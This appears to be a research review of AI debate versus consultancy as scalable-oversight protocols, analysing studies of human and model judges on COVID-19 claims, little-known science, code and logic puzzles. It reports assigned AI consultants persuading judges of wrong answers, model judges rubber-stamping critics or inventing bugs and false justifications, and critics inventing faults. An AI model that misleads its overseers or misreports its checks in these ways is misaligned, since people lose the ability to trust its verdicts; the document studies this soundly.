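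The flat line for debaters is hard to reconcile with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. In the study by Engels and colleagues, a debater's rating rises when judges choose wrongly, so if that finding held, stronger models should have had lower ratings as Houdinis. Engels and colleagues found no decline, even on QuALITY, though 20 questions may be too few to detect one.

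## Judges who begin with beliefs of their own

The judges at NYU knew nothing about the stories, so nearly all of them started close to 50%. People who judge claims about the real world often already know the answer or firmly believe the wrong one. A judge who gives the right verdict after a debate may have believed it before the debate began, so final accuracy reflects both what the judge already knew and what the protocol added.

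Researchers can separate the effect of help from what judges already believed by having a second group answer without help, as Kenton and colleagues did, or by asking each judge before and after the help. Asking twice also shows who changed their mind and in which direction, but people who have just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

A protocol's correction rate is the share of initially wrong judges who end up right, and its loss rate is the share of initially right judges who end up wrong.

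final accuracy = initial accuracy × (1 − loss rate) + (1 − initial accuracy) × correction rate

Suppose a protocol corrects 40% of wrong judges and misleads 10% of right ones. A group that starts with 50% of its judges right finishes at 65%, but a group that starts at 80% stays at 80%, even though the protocol corrects and misleads judges at the same rates in both. Gains are therefore hard to compare between groups that start at different levels.

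Prior knowledge can also make a protocol look better than it is. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in which Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a model about exam questions. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly than those who exchanged one or none. This fits a strategy of answering the questions you know yourself and accepting the model's answer on the rest. A person who does this can outperform both the model and an unaided person without checking the model's reasoning.

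### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges for their beliefs about COVID-19. From 650 candidates on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, they selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. A general belief does not settle such claims, since someone who is sure that masks work may still not know whether a homemade cloth mask blocks less than a surgical one.

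GPT-4o argued in both the debates and the consultancies, and had reference sources to cite. Both formats lasted three rounds and let judges ask questions. Consultants defended a randomly assigned answer. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session.

In the first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, from June 2025, people judged only COVID-19 claims, and debate's lead over consultancy was 10 percentage points. The latest version, from October 2025, adds human verdicts on climate change and gives the lead as 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, so it was presumably smaller on climate. The main COVID-19 results are the same in both versions, and the breakdown below is from the June version.

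| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues highlight an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. These figures are the differences between final accuracy in debate and final accuracy in consultancy, not the gains from before to after a debate. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by more than seven points and raised that of sceptics by five.

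Even that difference between the groups is uncertain. Debate's lead was statistically significant among mainstream judges (p < 0.01) but not among sceptics (p = 0.2), which might suggest that mainstream judges benefit more. The researchers tested this by fitting a model with an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of the protocol depends on the judge's beliefs. In terms of odds, debate's advantage was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptics, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13), so the data are compatible with an equal advantage in both groups.

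The groups who judged consultancies and debates also overlapped but differed in size. Participants averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that about 68 people judged consultancies and about 51 judged debates.

Consultancy changed judges' average accuracy only slightly, but its effect depended heavily on which answer the consultant defended. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant defended the wrong one. Consultants were persuasive either way, and the effects cancelled out because the answers were assigned at random. If judges kept responding like this, they would be more accurate with consultancy than with debate once consultants were right more than about 70% of the time. However, their accuracy might fall below 37% against consultants who had chosen the wrong answer themselves.

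### Deference to a system that is usually right

Judges' beliefs about the adviser matter as well as their beliefs about the subject. With assigned consultancy, an experiment can detect differences equally well when the adviser is right and when it is wrong, but it cannot show how much people defer to a system they expect to be right. Recchia and colleagues therefore let the model give its own answers and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

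In their first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated a probability, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then stated a probability again. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand and chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly. Before the chat, half of the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer.

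| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the chat | 55% |
| Participants after the chat | 71% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The participants learned from the model but scored lower than it did (p = 0.007). A participant who accepted all of its answers would have scored 75%.

Participants correctly answered 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Their accuracy on the questions it had got right works out at about 82%. These rates are close to the 37% and 84% in the COVID-19 consultancies, although this model was mistaken rather than defending an assigned side. The 72 correct answers overstate how often participants caught an error, because in 20 of those cases the model switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer from several replies, or both.

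People could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On average, the chat multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Those who had read arguments for both answers moved towards the model less and were more accurate when it was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this last comparison, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. A possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no significant difference either.

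In this design the model is right three times out of four, so only a quarter of the 768 answers show how people handle its errors. An even split would have given twice as many of these answers and made the margin of error on them about 30% smaller. The researchers accepted the larger margin to observe deference.

Participants in the first study spent a median of seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. For the second study, the researchers therefore paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Each participant gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

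Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19). The study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight percentage points, so a large benefit from the list is unlikely. After twenty minutes of research, both groups were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. They had also become more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that at least one item on the list would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but often fewer than half would. A participant who did not know where the error was could easily spend the time confirming correct parts of the answer.

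### Little-known science

Carro and colleagues wanted judges with weaker opinions than people have about COVID-19, so they wrote their questions about developments such as mirror life and exascale computing. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably exceed the speed of sound. They called participants who answered correctly "grounded" and those who answered incorrectly "erroneous". Participants then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. Participants' general and specific beliefs matched about 67% of the time.

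Next, each participant read a single debate or took part in a single consultancy, in which Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, and then chose again. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. They removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and sometimes dropped responses at random to balance the two belief groups. The attention check came after the arguments, so it could have removed different kinds of people from different protocols.

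The next table shows accuracy before and after the arguments. The p-values include a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which raises them to allow for the number of tests.

| Condition | People (grounded + erroneous) | Before | After | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 (48 + 32) | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 (47 + 45) | 41.30% | 57.61% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the topic | 89 (41 + 48) | 50.56% | 58.43% | 1.0 (against chance) |
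| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 (77 + 50) | 51.97% | 62.99% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 (57 + 48) | 50.48% | 54.29% | 1.0 |

These groups add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the stated total. The sizes of the last two groups were partly calculated from the published percentages.

For most of these comparisons, the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only people who changed their answer. If a protocol has no effect, a change from wrong to right should be as likely as the reverse. In the debate group of 92, 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. A larger share of people changed their minds in consultancy (43%) than in debate (25%), but those changes nearly cancelled out. Consultancy also raised average confidence more, from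 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in debate.

Most of debate's gain came from judges who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right after reading a debate. The accuracy of grounded judges rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant after correction.

### Was debate's gain larger than consultancy's?

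Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human accuracy but consultancy does not. For human judges, they report a separate before-and-after test for each protocol, but no direct test of debate against consultancy. The only single-judge protocols they compare directly are the two versions of debate.

A significant gain under one protocol and a non-significant gain under another do not establish that the protocols differ. Suppose judges gain 12 points under one protocol and 8 under another, each with a standard error of 5 points. The first gain is significant (p = 0.016) and the second is not (p = 0.11), but the difference between them is only 4 points, with a standard error of about 7. If the protocols were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than half the time. The non-significant result may mean only that the study was too small to detect a gain.

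The case for debate is stronger in this experiment than in that example, because consultancy led to a slight decline here, not just a smaller gain. The published figures allow a rough direct comparison, but the result depends on what is compared.

| Comparison of debate (92 people) with consultancy (80 people) | Difference | Approximate 95% interval | Approximate p, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
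| Accuracy before the arguments | −10 points | −25 to +5 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy afterwards | +9 points | −6 to +24 | 0.24 |
| Change in accuracy | +19 points | +2 to +36 | 0.03 |

Debate's lead is about twice as large in the last row as in the second because the debate group started ten points lower. The arguments cannot have caused that lower start, since participants had not yet read them. It could be due to chance (p = 0.19). It could also reflect differences between the participants, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate experiments and changed the pay during the study.

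A group that starts with lower accuracy can improve more easily. If a quarter of all judges changed their answers at random, a group starting at 41% would gain about four points, because it has more wrong answers than right ones to change, while a group starting at 51% would barely change. Random switching cannot explain 19 changes in one direction and four in the other, but the low starting accuracy probably inflated the 19-point difference.

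The people who later took part in discussions also read a debate and gave a verdict on the same question before talking to anyone, so their verdicts can be used to check the debate result. Combining them with the original debate group gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points instead of 16. This larger group started only three points below the consultancy group and finished about 10 points above it, so its gain was about 13 points larger. The uncorrected p-values for the differences in final accuracy and in gain are both roughly 0.1. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people judged these questions better after reading a debate, and weaker evidence that debate was better than consultancy.

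Carro and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the two versions of debate, which they take to suggest that the benefit carries over to a different question on the same topic. But the confidence interval for that comparison is so wide that the benefit might not carry over at all.

The correction and loss rates allow a comparison that depends less on judges' initial beliefs. Both rates can be calculated from the counts in the two debate studies.

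| Study and protocol | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (all 324 people) | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy in both studies was that fewer judges abandoned a right answer. It did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges in either study. If judges in both protocols had started at 50% accuracy, these rates would have put debate about 7 points ahead in the COVID-19 study and 11 points ahead in the study of little-known science.

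Much of this advantage comes from the choice of baseline. Judges in the COVID-19 consultancies abandoned 85 correct answers, 71 of them in sessions where the consultant defended the wrong side. When the consultant defended the right side, only 10% of initially correct judges changed their minds, a smaller share than in debate. An opponent mainly protects judges who start out correct and would otherwise hear only the case against their belief. Assigned consultancy puts about half of initially correct judges in that position.

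### Votes and discussions among judges

Combining several judges' verdicts might cancel out their individual errors. Carro and colleagues first tested this by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and taking each group's majority choice as its verdict. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from existing data, and the participants never met. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it (corrected p = 0.028). When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, with two more groups correct at each stage than in the unweighted vote.

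These were the largest gains in the study, but voting magnifies any change in individual accuracy near 50%. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each person is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time, and if each is right 58% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time. A 13-point gain for individuals therefore produces a gain of more than 19 points for the group. Debate did raise the accuracy of people in these groups by 13 points on average, so the voting result is about what the formula predicts. Voting also carries a risk, because a majority does worse than its members when they are each wrong more often than right.

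Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, with a researcher as neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a difference of one person, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person instead exchanged arguments with two models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant. As in consultancy and in the online research that Recchia and colleagues studied, people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

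### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Model judges already know many of the facts in these experiments. Without any assigned belief, the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested started with accuracies between 85% and 93%, which left little room for improvement. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved and none of the others changed significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate fell just short of significance (p = 0.068), while its decline after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, was significant (p = 0.041). The researchers also directly compared final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy and found no significant difference.

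To create model judges that started out wrong, the researchers wrote a right or wrong general belief into the model's instructions. The two protocols then had opposite effects on Claude Sonnet 4.

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| Wrong | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate moved the model further towards whatever it had been told to believe, while consultancy moved it away from that belief. These shifts nearly cancelled out when averaged over the two beliefs, and neither protocol changed accuracy significantly. Other models responded differently. With the wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%.

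Instructing a model to hold a belief is a doubtful substitute for using a judge that actually holds it. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective and ignore their general knowledge, but also allowed them to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

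Rahman and colleagues had more encouraging results with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human participants in age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. After debates, these judges were 78.5% accurate when the debaters were given the persona and 77.3% when they were not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and the human judges 70.1%. The researchers see potential in using such judges to supervise advanced models. But these are final accuracies, so they do not separate the effect of the debates from GPT-4o's prior knowledge of COVID-19. GPT-4o was also the debater, so the judge was no weaker than the system it judged.

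The personas did not make the model judge debates more like a person. Its verdicts matched the human judges' 66% of the time with personas and 68% without. Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time if they made their mistakes independently. Persona judges are therefore a poor way to predict how people with particular beliefs would respond to a debate.

Smaller models tended to favor whichever argument came first. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in two versions, with the argument for the true statement first in one and second in the other. Without an assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 68% and 27%. Both models had scored above 70% before reading the debates, so the order of the arguments could outweigh what they already knew.

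Panels of model judges did not reliably fix such errors. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, the discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% during discussion, but their members also had different personas, so the mix of models or the mix of personas could have helped.

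## Judging code and logic answers that the judge can see

In most experiments so far, the judge chose between two answers supplied by the experimenter. A judge that provides rewards in training more often sees a problem and one solution written by the model, and has to decide whether the solution is right. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything the experts saw. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate can help a great deal in that situation, but only for some pairs of models.

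### A critic that is free to agree

In this version of debate, a strong model called the proposer writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree or disagree with the solution and gives its reasons. Both then speak in two further rounds, and a weaker model labels the solution correct or incorrect. Neither debater is assigned a position to defend, and both win if the solution is right and the critic agreed.

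The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution. In two shorter formats, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's opening statement. The judge saw the same solution to a given problem in every format, except in some of the Gemini consultancies.

Julian Michael, who led the NYU study, objected to this design in the comments on a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). He called it a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate, and argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that their debates were not adversarial. Because their critic was trying to be right, their results are little evidence about a critic that is trying to mislead.

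The problems came from CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2. CodeContests+ is a set of competitive programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The researchers drew 1,000 of these problems and kept 976 after removing those that timed out. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce the exact grid for a new input. The researchers used all 120 puzzles in the evaluation set.

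### Scoring a judge when most solutions are right

The proposers solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, so the researchers used macro-F1 to avoid favouring a judge who approves everything. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. One judge approves all 100. Another approves 64 of the 80 right solutions and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The first judge is 80% accurate and the second 78%, although only the second can tell right solutions from wrong ones.

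Macro-F1 averages a score for right solutions and a score for wrong ones. For right solutions, the score is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of right solutions the judge approved, FP the number of wrong solutions it approved, and FN the number of right solutions it rejected. For wrong solutions, the number of correct rejections takes the place of TP.

| | Judge who approves everything | Judge who discriminates |
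|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| F1 on right solutions | 160/180 = 0.89 | 128/150 = 0.85 |
| F1 on wrong solutions | 0 | 28/50 = 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy, in the last row, is the average of the share of right solutions the judge approves and the share of wrong ones it rejects. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it over macro-F1, which changes with the mix of right and wrong solutions even when the judge stays the same. If 95 of the 100 solutions were right, the discriminating judge's macro-F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.57, while its balanced accuracy would still be 75%.

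Michael raised the related concern that debate could score higher than consultancy even if judges' verdicts were random in both. Macro-F1 favours judges who approve and reject in roughly equal numbers, and judges approve more often in consultancy than in debate. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who approves 90% at random has about 0.40.

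The researchers replied with figures from their largest programming experiment, in which the judge approved 79% of solutions in debate and 86% in consultancy. Random verdicts at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the observed difference was 14 points. Debate also led by 14 points in balanced accuracy, and by about eight in plain accuracy.

### Gains on three pairings out of five

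The researchers paired each debater with a weaker judge from the same model family. The table shows macro-F1 under both protocols and the gain in points (hundredths of macro-F1).

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | < 0.001 |
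| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | < 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.93 |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. For 976 problems, a computer draws 976 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates macro-F1 for both protocols on the same draw and records the difference. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

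Because there were five main comparisons, the researchers also considered a Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by five, the next smallest by four, and so on. The Opus p-value is the third smallest, so it becomes 3 × 0.003 = 0.009, and all three gains remain significant. The researchers did not correct across all of the paper's roughly 30 comparisons.

The researchers conclude from the two results near zero only that debate did not help by more than about three to five points, so it may still have had a smaller effect. The standard errors were about 1.2 points for gpt-oss and 1.7 for the smaller Qwen pairing. By their power calculation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.3 points for gpt-oss and 4.6 for the Qwen pairing.

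Three months earlier, in February 2026, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, had found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one. In one programming experiment where the judge saw two proposed solutions, it endorsed 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancy, and 30% when it saw only the solutions. The researchers suggested that when two wrong debaters argue confidently, the judge assumes that one of them must be right.

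The later paper attributes the 90% figure to faulty tests and ambiguous specifications instead. The researchers re-examined all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, the source of the February programming questions, and flagged problems in 57%. One task required a series covering a range of dates, including both endpoints. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved both programs, which the experiment recorded as two false endorsements.

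Bad tests cannot be the whole explanation, because debate also did worse than consultancy in most of the February comparisons on ARC-AGI puzzles, whose answers are reliable. The February study used much weaker models and measured accuracy instead of macro-F1, so comparing the two studies does not isolate what changed.

### What the critic adds

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues report that false endorsements fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. That is a share of all verdicts, so it understates the change for wrong solutions. Dividing by the number of wrong solutions gives these approximate rates:

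| Debater / judge | Wrong solutions the judge accepted: consultancy | Debate | Wrong solutions the critic accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 38% | 43% | 37% |

Judges rejected almost no more correct solutions than before. But even with a useful critic, they accepted between a fifth and a half of the incorrect ones.

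One programming problem shows how a critic can help. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s only when it was less than n or above a maximum, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the solution, it worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no error and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then made up its own test, with three nodes and a total of three, which is below the minimum of five, and rejected the program.

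In another problem, the judge ignored a correct criticism. The proposer's program gave the wrong output when n was 0, and the critic named that input. In its table of checks, the judge wrote that the program handled n = 0 with a special rule, but the program had no such rule. The judge approved it with 99% confidence.

Critics can also invent faults. On the logic puzzles, they objected to a correct solution in fewer than 2% of their decisions, compared with 3% to 11% on code. The researchers suggest that a judge who cannot run a program can easily believe a false account of what it does, whereas a false rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with the worked examples.

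### The two proposed conditions

Debate helped in only three of the five pairings, although the debater was better at judging solutions than at producing them in all five. A common argument for debate is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

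To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program or working out the rule. The rates below cover only correct verdicts. The critics' scores are calculated from the paper's counts of their right and wrong decisions.

| Debater / judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's, solution alone | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
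|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% |

The critic was 12 to 19 points better than the judge in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge or worse, and the judge checked less itself after reading the critic's argument. When the gpt-oss judge had only the critic's opening to read, it checked the solution in just 16% of its correct verdicts.

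The first condition is less informative than it seems, because it would hold even for a judge that checked nothing. A judge that simply copied the critic would get the critic's score, so its gain over judging alone would equal the difference between the critic's score and its own unaided score. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within about three points of the critic's, which is close to what copying would produce.

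In the follow-up post, Elasky and colleagues concede that much of this may be "rubber stamping". The larger Qwen judge labelled 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is probably because the problems the critic gets wrong are harder, so the judge is likely to get them wrong too. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may tend to make the same mistakes.

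This is hard to reconcile with a judge that checks 98% of the time. One possible explanation is that the rates leave out wrong verdicts, where blind agreement would do the harm. A judge can also check superficially and then side with the critic anyway. No person had verified the labels that Claude Opus assigned, but a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss as labelling noise.

The researchers call their conditions a hypothesis because five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and the researchers had considered other measures, including the judge's general ability, before choosing this one. In every pairing, either both conditions were met or neither was, so it is unclear whether both are necessary. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so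 some other aspect of ability may explain their success.

A rerun with a stronger judge gives the first condition some independent support. The researchers kept the Qwen debates on programming but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had argued in them. The judge's score on solutions alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, its score after debates stayed the same, and debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

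A later study, *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), tested how much a judge's performance depends on whether it can verify what it reads. Six models were asked to accept or reject patches that AI coding agents had written to fix software problems. When the models were given an organised but unverified list of requirements and possible omissions, they caught more defective patches but also rejected more good ones. On a set of 32 patches, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective ones and 86% of the good ones. Larger models were not consistently better reviewers.

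When the reviewers saw the results of the official tests, five of the six improved on both counts, and two made no mistakes on 122 patches. But the same tests determined which patches counted as correct, so this mostly shows that the models could use a decisive result. Guo and colleagues present this performance as an upper limit. With automatically generated tests instead, their system caught 76% of the defective patches but wrongly rejected 66% of the good ones. A critic faces the same problem, since it must find an objection that the judge can verify and that does not apply equally well to correct work.

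### Rebuttals and extra computation

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems, and the differences in macro-F1 were not significant. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but the judge was no more accurate overall.

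Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to models that have not been trained to debate. Rebuttals may matter more when models are optimised to win. Kenton and colleagues found in their 2026 training experiments that an additional debate round made up for a weaker judge. In a 2026 experiment with only 28 questions, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting the most successful of many sampled answers. Adding a rebuttal improved the selected solutions on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but made them worse on formal proofs.

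Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, which could explain its advantage. As a control, the researchers had two consultants independently solve each programming problem and defend their solutions. Compared with a single consultant, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing (p = 0.24) and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one (p = 0.003). They did not run this control on the logic puzzles.

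The paper's counts of tokens (the units of text that models process) provide a better control. In the larger Qwen pairing, consultancy used about 38,000 tokens per problem and scored 0.692, while the solution with just the critic's opening used about 31,000 and scored 0.846. In both logic pairings, judges also did better with the critic's opening than with consultancy, and it used fewer tokens, so extra computation cannot explain the gains.

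### How much depends on the judge's instructions

Under the original instructions, the judge had to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, mark a solution wrong only if it could name an input on which the solution failed, and lean towards approval when in doubt. The researchers noticed that judges sometimes invented bugs to meet these demands. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for an indexing error that the previous line of code prevented.

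They then removed the four instructions and had both Qwen judges assess the same debates and consultancies again.

| Judge | Instructions | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
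| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (p = 0.12) |

With the weaker judge, the simpler instructions halved debate's original 14-point gain by improving consultancy. About half of that gain therefore came from instructions that had weakened the consultancy baseline.

The judge must have accepted fewer wrong solutions under the simpler instructions, which raised its macro-F1 to 0.774. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the original wording made the judge overrule correct solutions, but that can explain only part of the gain. Wrongly rejected solutions made up just 3.5% of the original consultancy verdicts, and approving all of them would have raised macro-F1 to only about 0.73.

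The new estimate of 7.3 points lies outside the original 95% interval of 10.5 to 17.8. This can happen because the bootstrap measures only how much the result might change with a different sample of problems. It holds the instructions fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from changing them, which turned out to be larger than the sampling error. Adding more problems would narrow the interval but still leave out that uncertainty.

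The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable figure for this pairing, but two sets of instructions are too few to show how much the estimate could vary. They did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler wording, so the 14.0 and 15.7 points there could also include a handicap for consultancy.

Simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every format, by two to seven points, partly because the software could no longer read 13% of its debate verdicts. Choosing the best instructions for each protocol on one set of problems and testing them on another would make the comparison fairer.

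Other research has found the same sensitivity in model judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions and two judges, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons. It concludes that "the judge" is the combination of a model and a prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that accuracy can hide such changes if some verdicts switch from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Debate's steady scores in the Qwen experiment therefore do not show that the individual verdicts were stable.

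### Mathematics in the follow-up

The paper left out mathematics because models in pilot debates sometimes reached the right number through faulty reasoning, which grading only the final answer would miss. In one pilot, the proposer assumed the crucial step of an argument and the critic let it pass, but the answer was correct. Had the critic objected, it would have been right about the reasoning but graded as wrong because the final answer matched the key. In the first version of their post, Elasky and colleagues reported that this also happened on recent olympiad problems, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. They recommended grading the steps instead.

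The June 2026 rewrite of the post nevertheless added results for three collections of olympiad-level problems, still graded on the final answer. Each pairing judged between 721 and 745 solutions, and the table gives macro-F1.

| Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
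| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
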